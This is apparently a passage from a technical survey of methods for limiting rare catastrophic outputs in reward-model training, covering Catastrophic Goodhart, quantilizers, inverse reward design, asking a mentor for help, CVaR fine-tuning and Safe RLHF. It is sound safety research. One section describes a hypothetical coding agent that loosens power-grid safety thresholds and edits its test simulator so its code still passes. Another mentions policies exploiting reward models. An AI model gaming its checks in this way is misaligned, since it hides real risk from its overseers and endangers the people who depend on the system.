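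The policy's true quality improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Accuracy mattered more later, because policies trained on inaccurate scores stopped improving sooner, and some may get worse. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the early gain (correlation 0.94).

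Training can fail to remove rare harms even when the scores have high variance. If an output has probability $p$ and scores $\Delta$ below all the others, it contributes $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the variance. With a gap of 4.6, that is about 0.02 for an output that occurs once in 1,000 samples and 0.00002 for one that occurs once in a million. A half-point difference between two equally common reply styles contributes 0.0625, about 3,000 times as much as the one-in-a-million output. Training on such scores would quickly improve the policy's style but barely affect the rare output.

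### Why the KL penalty may not contain errors

The KL penalty is meant to stop the policy from moving too far towards outputs whose scores are wrongly high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it.

The score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

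The proof constructs such a policy. Let $Q(t)$ be the chance that the reference model's output scores above $t$. The new policy produces outputs from this group with probability $c/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model. It gains at least about $t$ on a fraction $c/t$ of its outputs, so its average score rises by at least about $c$. For large $t$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,Q(t)}$$

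With a heavy tail, $\log(1/Q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The gain stays at $c$, which can be any number.

For example, let $Q(t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% produces a divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to 0.001% gives at least the same gain with a divergence of only about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, $Q(t) = e^{-t}$, reaching either target probability produces a divergence of about 10, so moving to rarer outputs does not reduce the divergence.

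The formula for the optimal policy does not apply in the heavy-tailed case, because its normalising constant $Z(x)$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference model, is infinite for every β. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum.

Such a policy is almost identical to the reference model, so if true value is light-tailed, its outputs are on average no better. "Catastrophic" here means that training loses all its benefit, not that the outputs are harmful. The same theorem applies to harm, however. If a few possible outputs are so harmful that harm is heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference model can do enormous expected harm.

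Training may not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the KL divergence will both grow during training, and true value may grow with them. They are more concerned about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then raise its score by producing more extreme errors and giving up quality elsewhere.

### When the penalty does work

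The penalty gives good results if true value and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true value then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that true value has no upper limit and the scores have a continuous distribution. A case with normal distributions shows why. Training to the optimum multiplies each output's probability by

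$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$. If $V$ starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its mean after training is $1/\beta$, however large the errors are.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, optimising the measure does little damage. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, higher scores go with worse results once the measure is very high.

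Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. The tail of Starling's scores was ambiguous for the random strings but looked light for the Llama texts, which are closer to what a real policy writes.

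They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search did not cover every possible sequence, so it could have missed some with much higher scores.

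These measurements provide little information about missed catastrophes. Suppose an answer that recommends a fatal dose has a true value of −1,000,000, and the reward model scores it 1, like any decent answer. The error is 1,000,001, but a plot of the scores would show nothing unusual. Kwa and colleagues note that errors can be heavy-tailed even when scores are light-tailed, although they consider this unlikely. Such a mismatch occurs whenever a reward model gives ordinary scores to extremely harmful outputs.

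In these cases, error and true value also depend on each other, since the error is large because the output is bad. Even much milder dependence can make the guarantee fail. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for very good and very bad outputs and normally distributed with mean zero for those in between, so the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. But the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings no benefit in the limit.

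### Changing the penalty or capping the score

One response is to replace the KL divergence with one that penalizes the policy more for making very rare outputs common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a Rényi divergence of order above 1. The optimal policy then reweights outputs by a power of the score instead of an exponential. For a fixed limit on the divergence, the expected score can no longer grow without bound if the scores have sub-Weibull tails, which fall at least as fast as $\exp(-t^\theta)$ for some positive θ. This includes some heavy tails, but not power laws such as the $t^{-3}$ in the example above. The new penalty also leaves the odds between two outputs with equal scores unchanged.

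Another option is to cap the score, because a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can be harmful when extreme values are real. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a huge one. For catastrophic outputs, it would make sense to cap only the high scores, which is enough to keep $Z(x)$ finite and still allows a fatal dose to score far below an insult.

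### Staying close to trusted behaviour

None of these changes gives the policy any information about harms that the reward model misses. Developers can instead limit the harm a wrong score can cause. Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would probably take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

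Restricting the choice to this fraction multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c]$$

If the trusted distribution recommends a fatal dose once in a million replies, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in 10,000, however wrong the scores are. The KL penalty alone gives no such limit. At β = 1, scoring an output 10 points too high multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Best-of-N selection has a limit like the quantilizer's. It can return only one of its N samples, so it makes any output at most N times more likely.

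The limit depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. With $q = 0.01$, guaranteeing a catastrophic output rate of at most one in a billion would require a trusted distribution with a rate of at most one in 100 billion. A smaller $q$ allows more improvement in quality but weakens the guarantee.

Taylor also shows that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where they make many choices in a row. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps with $q = 0.1$, a harmful sequence of steps can become ten billion times more likely. Quantilizing whole plans instead of steps, or whole replies instead of words, limits the increase to a factor of 10, but it requires sampling and scoring complete plans or replies.

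### Treating the reward as evidence

A quantilizer limits the damage from a wrong score without identifying where the score is likely to be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses information about how the designer chose the reward. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target and stay off the grass. She tests the reward on maps with only grass and dirt. When the robot later encounters lava, the reward contains no penalty for it, and the shortest path to the target goes straight through the lava.

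Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, to be read in light of the maps she had in mind. The method assumes that she was likely to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour on those maps. If $\tilde w$ is the stated reward and $w$ a candidate for the true one, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(k\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true value under } w \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces}]\big)$$

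where $k$ reflects how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the true reward. The maps contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it fit the evidence equally well.

The robot then needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the direct path takes five steps and crosses one patch of lava, and the detour takes nine steps and avoids the lava. The lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10. If the robot uses the average value, 0, the direct path scores −5 and the detour −9, so it takes the direct path. If it assumes the worst value, −10, the direct path scores −15, so it takes the detour.

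In simulations, robots that combined this inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. The method also worked when the robots had no lava sensor and relied on 50 raw measurements. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. The other robots' inference became harder because it relied on behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

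Worst-case planning also needs a zero point. If every candidate reward gives one action a value of exactly zero, the robot chooses that action unless another has a positive value under all of them. The action may have a value of zero only because of how the designer set up the features. Reward models learned from comparisons have the same problem, since their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Measuring rewards relative to the behaviour seen in training worked best in these experiments, but the researchers expect the best zero point to depend on the situation.

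The method has only been shown to work in small grid worlds with linear rewards. It requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards, and the candidates must include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases.

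### Declining to act

If nobody is available to answer, a system can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes an agent that receives one input after another and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent learns only from the cases where it acts.

Many learning algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. The paper's first theorem shows that this fails when inputs can be extremely unfamiliar, because trying an action even once, without regard to the input, can have an infinite expected loss. The agent therefore needs a way to recognise which inputs are safe to experiment on.

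Liaw and Plaut assume that acting is beneficial on a fully familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. If the reward for acting is 1 on the familiar input and $L = 2$, it cannot be negative within a distance of 0.5, but it could be as low as -5 at a distance of 3. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops acting in any part of that region where there is evidence of harm. Its average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches zero over time.

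Caution does not help if every input is far from the familiar ones. The agent cannot tell whether acting would earn a reward of 1 or cause a disaster, and it can only find out by risking the disaster. Always abstaining avoids the disaster but might miss a benefit on every input. No algorithm can guarantee an average loss that approaches zero in this situation.

Both main assumptions are doubtful for language models. A refusal is not always harmless, since a parent who gets no answer may guess the dose. Similar prompts can also need very different answers. Changing "8 kg" to "80 kg" in a question about a dose adds only one character, but the right dose for a person who weighs 80 kg could kill a child who weighs 8 kg. The amount of data the method needs also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

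### Asking a person

Asking for help lets an agent learn about dangerous actions without trying them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step. The agent's objective is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. It never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

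They prove that, in general, an agent must keep asking at a rate that does not fall to zero, or in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, either of two actions could be safe, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks only a few hundred questions. It has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, but after half a million wrong guesses the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

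The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the usual sense. A second assumption, called local generalisation, is that advice for one input works almost as well for a similar one. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ on input $x$ and $m(x)$ is the mentor's action, then

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that contradict the mentor. It queries the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever its chosen policy recommends an action that the mentor has not recommended for any sufficiently similar input. The random queries keep mistakes infrequent, and the queries about unfamiliar inputs keep each mistake small. Given enough time, the algorithm becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of inputs on which it queries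 the mentor falls to zero.

That share can fall very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the bound on it after $T$ steps is proportional to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. After a million steps, this expression is 10% with $n = 1$ and 72% with $n = 10$. Halving the 72% would take about four trillion times as many steps. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so the bound is useless for them unless a few of those numbers contain the relevant information. The bound covers the worst case, and a real system might need far fewer questions.

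Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents whose actions can't be undone. For example, an agent that deletes a hospital's records cannot restore them by working well afterwards. The agent must also do useful work, not just avoid disasters. Under similar assumptions, its average reward approaches the mentor's, and it again asks for help less and less often. The experience it needs still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

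The guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor's judgement. A mentor who is wrong about the safe dose of a painkiller passes that mistake on to the agent. Human attention is another limit. A service that produces a billion outputs a day and asks a mentor about 1% of them would need ten million answers a day.

### Whether capable optimisers tend towards catastrophe

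So far the danger has come from particular errors in the score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that almost any fixed objective becomes dangerous if a sufficiently capable system optimises it. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes and not on the actions that lead to them.

They give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

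Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, such as one that makes a robot fall over and lie still. The second is the value when a highly capable agent optimises a reward unrelated to those preferences. They expect the second to be much lower, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

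Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a safe reward must contain:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. The number $b$ is slightly above the second baseline, and $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over possible environments. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be achievable. A reward that identifies only one safe outcome is of little use if the agent cannot reach that outcome, so the reward has to identify many.

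This minimum depends heavily on the numbers assumed. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a billion, it is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is far more than a typical preference dataset contains, since each comparison supplies at most one bit. But a reward model built on a language model also draws on a vast amount of text about what people value. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, suggesting that specifying one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

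The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. Real reward models generalise, though imperfectly. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely changes the conclusion, because similar outcomes are likely to be either all achievable or all unachievable.

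That argument is weaker for broad cells. A capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in which the power stays on and nobody is hurt. If all such outcomes formed one cell, $p$ would be close to 1 and the minimum in the example would fall to about 2.3 bits. But the broader a cell is, the less likely its outcomes are to be equally good. A capable agent could look for the exceptions, such as a grid that has no outages because someone has disabled its safety thresholds. How serious the problem is therefore depends on how well reward models recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm, which the theorem does not settle.

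Other assumptions of the theorem only partly fit language models. Its agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible reward. Developers usually stop training long before that point, then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues say it is still an open question when such frozen models are safe. They also suggest updating the reward as people see what the agent does, but the theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes a fixed objective.

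The theorem also concerns harm that results from competence. In its setting, simple or random behaviour is safe. But a chatbot may recommend a fatal dose because it knows too little about medicine, and making it more capable could reduce that risk.

Limiting optimisation can also help within the theory. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a reward with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the safe baseline if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that baseline. They call this Goldilocks' law, because too little optimisation achieves nothing and too much is catastrophic. The proof shows that a suitable combination of reward and penalty exists, but it does not provide a way to find one or to recognise when optimisation has gone too far.

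## Training on the worst outputs instead of the average

The standard objective depends only on the average score, so it can favour a policy that occasionally does great harm, even if the reward model gives the harmful output its lowest score. Developers can train the policy to raise the scores of its worst outputs, or change the scores so that low ones count for more.

### How an average hides a catastrophe

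Suppose two policies answer the parent's question about the painkiller. All of policy A's replies score 1.0. Policy B's replies score 1.1 in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case the reply recommends a fatal dose and scores −4. B's average is 1.095, so training on the average favors B.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score of the worst fraction α of a policy's outputs. At α = 1%, the worst ten of B's 1,000 replies are the fatal one and nine that score 1.1, and their average is 0.59. The result depends heavily on α:

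| Share of outputs counted | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the ordinary average) | 1.00 | 1.095 | B |
| Worst 10% | 1.00 | 1.05 | B |
| Worst 1% | 1.00 | 0.59 | A |
| Worst 0.1% | 1.00 | −4.00 | A |

If a failure has probability $p$ and scores $\Delta$ below the policy's other outputs, it lowers the CVaR by $p\Delta/\alpha$, provided that $\alpha$ is at least $p$. In the example, this reduction outweighs B's advantage of 0.1 only if $\alpha$ is below 5.1%. If the fatal reply occurred once in a million times, $\alpha$ would have to be below about one in 20,000. So the fraction $\alpha$ can be somewhat larger than the failure rate, but not much.

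The problem is partly that the score understates the harm. A reward model learns a gap of about 5.1 when annotators mislabel 0.6% of such pairs, however severe the harm is. If the fatal reply were scored at its true value, say −10,000, B's ordinary average would be −8.9 and A would win without any special objective. CVaR partly makes up for scores that understate harm. If the scores were accurate, using CVaR would be a choice to be more cautious than the average requires.

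### The formal definition

Let $Z$ be the score of a random output. The value at risk is the cutoff for the worst fraction α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

Papers often define CVaR as the average of all scores at or below this cutoff. That works for continuous scores but not when many outputs tie. In the example, the 1% cutoff for policy B is 1.1, and every reply scores 1.1 or less, so this definition gives the ordinary average of 1.095. The variational form avoids the problem:

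$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

where $(t)_+$ is $t$ if positive and zero otherwise. Raising $\eta$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts $1/\alpha$ times the share of outputs below $\eta$. This is worthwhile until the share reaches α, so the best $\eta$ is the cutoff. For policy B it is 1.1, and the formula gives 1.1 − 0.001 × 5.1 / 0.01 = 0.59.

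For a fixed $\eta$, the formula is the average of a modified score. Every score above $\eta$ counts as $\eta$, so a policy gains nothing by improving outputs that already score above $\eta$. Each point by which a score falls below $\eta$ counts $1/\alpha$ times.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, also describe CVaR as the lowest average an adversary can reach by reweighting outputs, with no weight above $1/\alpha$ and an average weight of 1. At α = 1%, the adversary can multiply the weight of B's fatal reply by 100, which raises its share of the total from 0.1% to 10%. The lowest average is then 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.59. This adversary reweights the policy's outputs, whereas the one behind the pessimistic score reweighted the plausible scores of a single output.

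CVaR is also used outside language models. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to flow models, which gradually transform random noise into data, and argues that the average reward gives too weak an incentive to improve the worst results.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

The usual way to train on CVaR is to sample a batch of $B$ outputs, estimate the cutoff $\hat q$ from their rewards $R_i$, and update the policy in the direction

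$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q}(R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The factor $R_i - \hat q$ is never positive, so the update directly lowers the probability of bad outputs but never directly raises that of good ones. Suppose four outputs have rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −6. At α = 50%, the cutoff is 2, and the update pushes the last output's probability down twice as hard as the ordinary update would. At α = 25%, the cutoff is −6, so that output's factor is zero and the update leaves the policy unchanged. The method needs several outputs from the tail in each batch to work.

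*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version. It starts from a model fine-tuned on positive examples so that some of its outputs are already good. In each iteration, the policy writes one continuation for each of 128 prompts. The method scores each continuation with a fixed reward model, subtracts the KL penalty, and applies an ordinary PPO update using only the continuations with the lowest resulting scores.

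The method starts by training on all outputs and gradually narrows to the worst ones, because a policy that trains only on failures from the start gets few examples of how to turn a hostile prompt into a good reply. In the experiment with film reviews, training ran for 194 iterations with a target of α = 40%. The first 30 iterations used all 128 outputs. The number then fell at a constant rate to 52 at iteration 185 and stayed there, so only the last ten iterations used the target fraction.

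The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, the model continued a film review and earned a higher reward for more positive text. In the other two, it continued Wikipedia comments or web text and earned a higher reward for less toxic text. Most experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The table shows the average reward on the prompts with the lowest scores.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse |
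|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 results are averages over three training runs. On film reviews, the standard deviation across runs was about 0.4 to 0.5, so the improvement there is less certain than its size suggests. The GPT-J result comes from one run that covered only 70% of the training data.

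These results provide little evidence about rare catastrophes, because the target fractions were 40% for film reviews and 20% for Wikipedia comments, and at either level policy B would beat policy A. The method also sorts single outputs from many prompts, so the "worst" outputs it selects are mostly replies to hostile prompts, not rare bad replies to ordinary ones. Sorting across prompts makes sense for a sentiment or toxicity classifier, whose scores share a scale. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so a reply could fall in the bottom 20% just because its prompt has low scores.

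### One model for several risk levels

A policy trained this way has one fixed level of caution. A service might need more caution for medical questions than for fiction, and training a model for each level is expensive. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one policy that takes α as an input. They also compute CVaR separately for each prompt, so it measures the spread among replies to the same prompt.

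The method uses the variational form. A second network predicts the cutoff $\eta$ from the prompt and α. In each step, the method samples prompts and values of α, and the policy writes several replies to each prompt. A reply's regularised reward $G$ is its score minus the KL charge. The method replaces it with

$$u = \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta - G)_+$$

and updates the policy to favour replies with higher $u$, with a small correction for the KL charge. At α = 10% and $\eta$ = 1, a reply with $G$ = −4 gets −49, while every reply above the cutoff gets 1. The method also updates the cutoff. At this α, each reply above it pushes it up by one unit and each reply below it pushes it down by nine, so it settles where a tenth of the replies are below.

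The value of α changes the policy's parameters. The method learns five sets of small adjustments to the model's attention layers, and a small network computes how to mix them for each α. This adds about 1% more parameters to Pythia-70M, the main test model.

Liu and colleagues trained at α = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested at the levels in between. The table compares their model with models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at one fixed level. The safety figures are a harm model's scores with the sign reversed, and the film-review figures are the probability of positive sentiment, so higher is better for both.

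| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Liu and colleagues' single model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each risk level. Stating the risk level in an untrained model's prompt worked poorly, with a score of 0.98 on the worst 20% in the safety task. When the language model Gemma 4 judged safety instead, the separately trained models did slightly better, winning 52–56% of comparisons.

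The smallest α used in training was 10%, which is far too large for an output that occurs once in a million replies. The paper's proof that the model does nearly as well at untrained values of α covers only values between the lowest and highest used in training, so it does not justify setting α to 0.01% later. The paper gives no rule for choosing α, but notes that people in energy planning often use values from 1% to 10%. A user who can change α can make the model less cautious, so the paper recommends restricting α to a tested range in high-stakes uses.

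### Penalising low scores more steeply

Another approach keeps the average but transforms each score before training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, compare their own method with training on an exponential penalty:

$$r' = r - a\,e^{-b r}$$

High scores barely change, and low scores fall faster the lower they are. With $a = b = 1$, policy A's average becomes 0.63 and policy B's 0.71, so B still scores higher. With $b = 2$, the fatal reply's score falls from −4 to about −2,985, which lowers B's average to −2.0, and A scores higher. If the fatal reply occurred only once in a million times, $b = 3$ would be enough. As failures become rarer, the steepness $b$ has to increase much more slowly than the failure rate falls, whereas α has to shrink in proportion to the failure rate. But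 increasing $b$ also makes the transformed score extremely sensitive to the reward model's score. At $b = 3$, a fatal reply that scores −3.5 instead of −4 gets less than a quarter of the penalty, and a harmless reply that the reward model mistakenly scores −4 gets a penalty of about 163,000.

They also tried subtracting a constant from every score below a threshold. In the two-policy example, a constant of about 95 would be enough to make A win. In preliminary tests with a small model, the subtraction worked about as well as the exponential penalty. The best threshold was higher than the one they used to count bad outputs, perhaps because the model generalised from the milder cases.

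Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reduce the value of high scores instead. They train on

$$u = \log \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reply to the same prompt that is good enough. For harmlessness, this was a standard refusal. For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's replies. Subtracting it also removes the arbitrary zero point. If one reply beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better one by 10, but training on $u$ multiplies them by only 1.01.

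In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, training on the transformed scores led to higher win rates at every KL distance from the starting model. At about the same distance, the policy trained on transformed scores produced fewer outputs with very low or very high scores. It was also less likely to exploit the reward model by telling people to consult a professional.

However, the curve is nearly a straight line far below the reference, so the score gap between a bad reply and a catastrophic one stays about the same. With a reference score of 1, policy A averages −0.69 and policy B averages −0.65, so B still scores higher. The method mainly keeps training from pursuing small improvements to replies that are already good.

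*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a third transformation. It first replaces each score with $x$, the share of the reference model's replies to the same prompt that the output beats, then applies a function of $x$ chosen to suit how people will use the model. When an attacker samples $N$ replies and keeps the most harmful, training on $-e^{-5x}$ or $-e^{-10x}$ works almost as well as the best transformation for $N$ = 2 and $N$ = 4.

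Ranks make scores comparable across prompts, but they discard how much worse one output is than another. If an output at quantile $x$ scores $-e^{-10x}$, one at the bottom 0.1% gets −0.99 and one at the bottom 1% gets −0.90, whether the first is fatal or only slightly ruder than the second, and no output can score below −1. An attacker who samples four replies per attempt would find a one-in-a-million output only about four times in a million attempts, so training against that attacker does little to make such outputs rarer.

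### What tail training costs

A simple implementation of CVaR training discards every sample outside the worst fraction α, as Zhao and colleagues point out. At α = 0.1%, it keeps about 8 outputs from a batch of 8,192. If those 8 vary as much as the whole batch, their average is about 32 times noisier than the batch average. A one-in-a-million output would still be missing from nearly every batch, so the update would mostly act on the worst of the ordinary replies. Transformed scores use the whole batch, but they don't help with outputs that the policy never samples. A later section covers learned sampling of bad outputs, which addresses this problem.

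The choice of baseline also matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained on bad samples with those samples' average as the baseline, the policy soon learned to produce bad outputs, because the update made the bad samples above that average more likely. Chaudhary and colleagues also train their baseline only on the outputs they keep, but their results show no sign of this failure.

Wrong labels also do more damage when α is small. Ni and Lai study a learner that receives one comparison per round while an adversary flips up to $C$ labels. After $K$ rounds, their upper bound on the learner's total shortfall from the best policy has one main term proportional to $\sqrt{K/\alpha}$ and another proportional to $C/\alpha$. Reducing α from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. The analysis assumes that rewards are linear in known features. Their defence gives less weight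 to the kinds of comparison for which the reward model has little training data. This limits the damage from a flipped label, but it might also slow learning from the few comparisons that involve a rare catastrophe.

The effect on average quality varies. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% reduced the film-review result for the worst 80% of replies from 0.89 to 0.79, but slightly improved the same measure on the safety task. Chaudhary and colleagues found that risk-averse training raised GPT-J's average reward on film reviews from 1.01 to 1.24. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews, and with GPT-2 this effect grew as α fell. The reward in all these tasks measured only sentiment or harm. A general assistant's average quality could suffer more, because the assistant could become evasive, as with training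 on a low quantile.

### When the catastrophe does not rank last

All these methods depend on the reward model giving the catastrophic output one of its lowest scores. If policy B's fatal reply scored 1.1 like the others, B's CVaR would be 1.1 at every α, and no transformation of the score alone could separate the fatal reply from the good ones.

CVaR can miss a fatal reply that has a low score if enough harmless replies score even lower. Suppose that 10% of each policy's replies are clumsy but harmless and score −5, below the fatal reply's −4. For any α up to 10%, CVaR counts only the clumsy replies, and the two policies tie. A wins if α is between 10% and 15.1%, and B wins above that. If the fatal reply occurs once in a million times, A wins only between 10% and about 10.005%, a range too narrow to find in practice. Training would eventually make the clumsy replies rarer, but until then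 it would do nothing about the fatal one.

This situation is plausible. The reward model that Revel and colleagues measured scored harmful text only a little lower than harmless text, so many harmful outputs probably scored higher than some harmless ones. Developers can check for this by counting how many of the policy's ordinary replies score below each catastrophic one in the held-out test set of severe cases. If many do, a smaller α makes the problem worse. Taking the tail average of a separate harm score would make more sense, because that score would not penalise clumsiness.

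## Putting a separate limit on harm

When a single score combines helpfulness and harm, small gains in helpfulness can offset a risk of serious harm, and a clumsy reply can rank below one that could kill someone. Developers can instead train a second model, called the cost model, to measure only harm. They then train the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harm this model measures below a limit.

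### A second score for harm

*Safe RLHF*, from researchers at Peking University, introduced this approach for language models in 2023. Annotators first mark each reply as safe or harmful, with "safe" meaning that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compare two replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so an annotator who gives only one overall verdict has to decide which quality matters more. Annotators agreed on 61.7% of such overall verdicts, compared with 69.0% of separate helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of separate safety judgements.

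The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model $R$. The cost model $C$ learns from both the harm comparisons and the safety labels:

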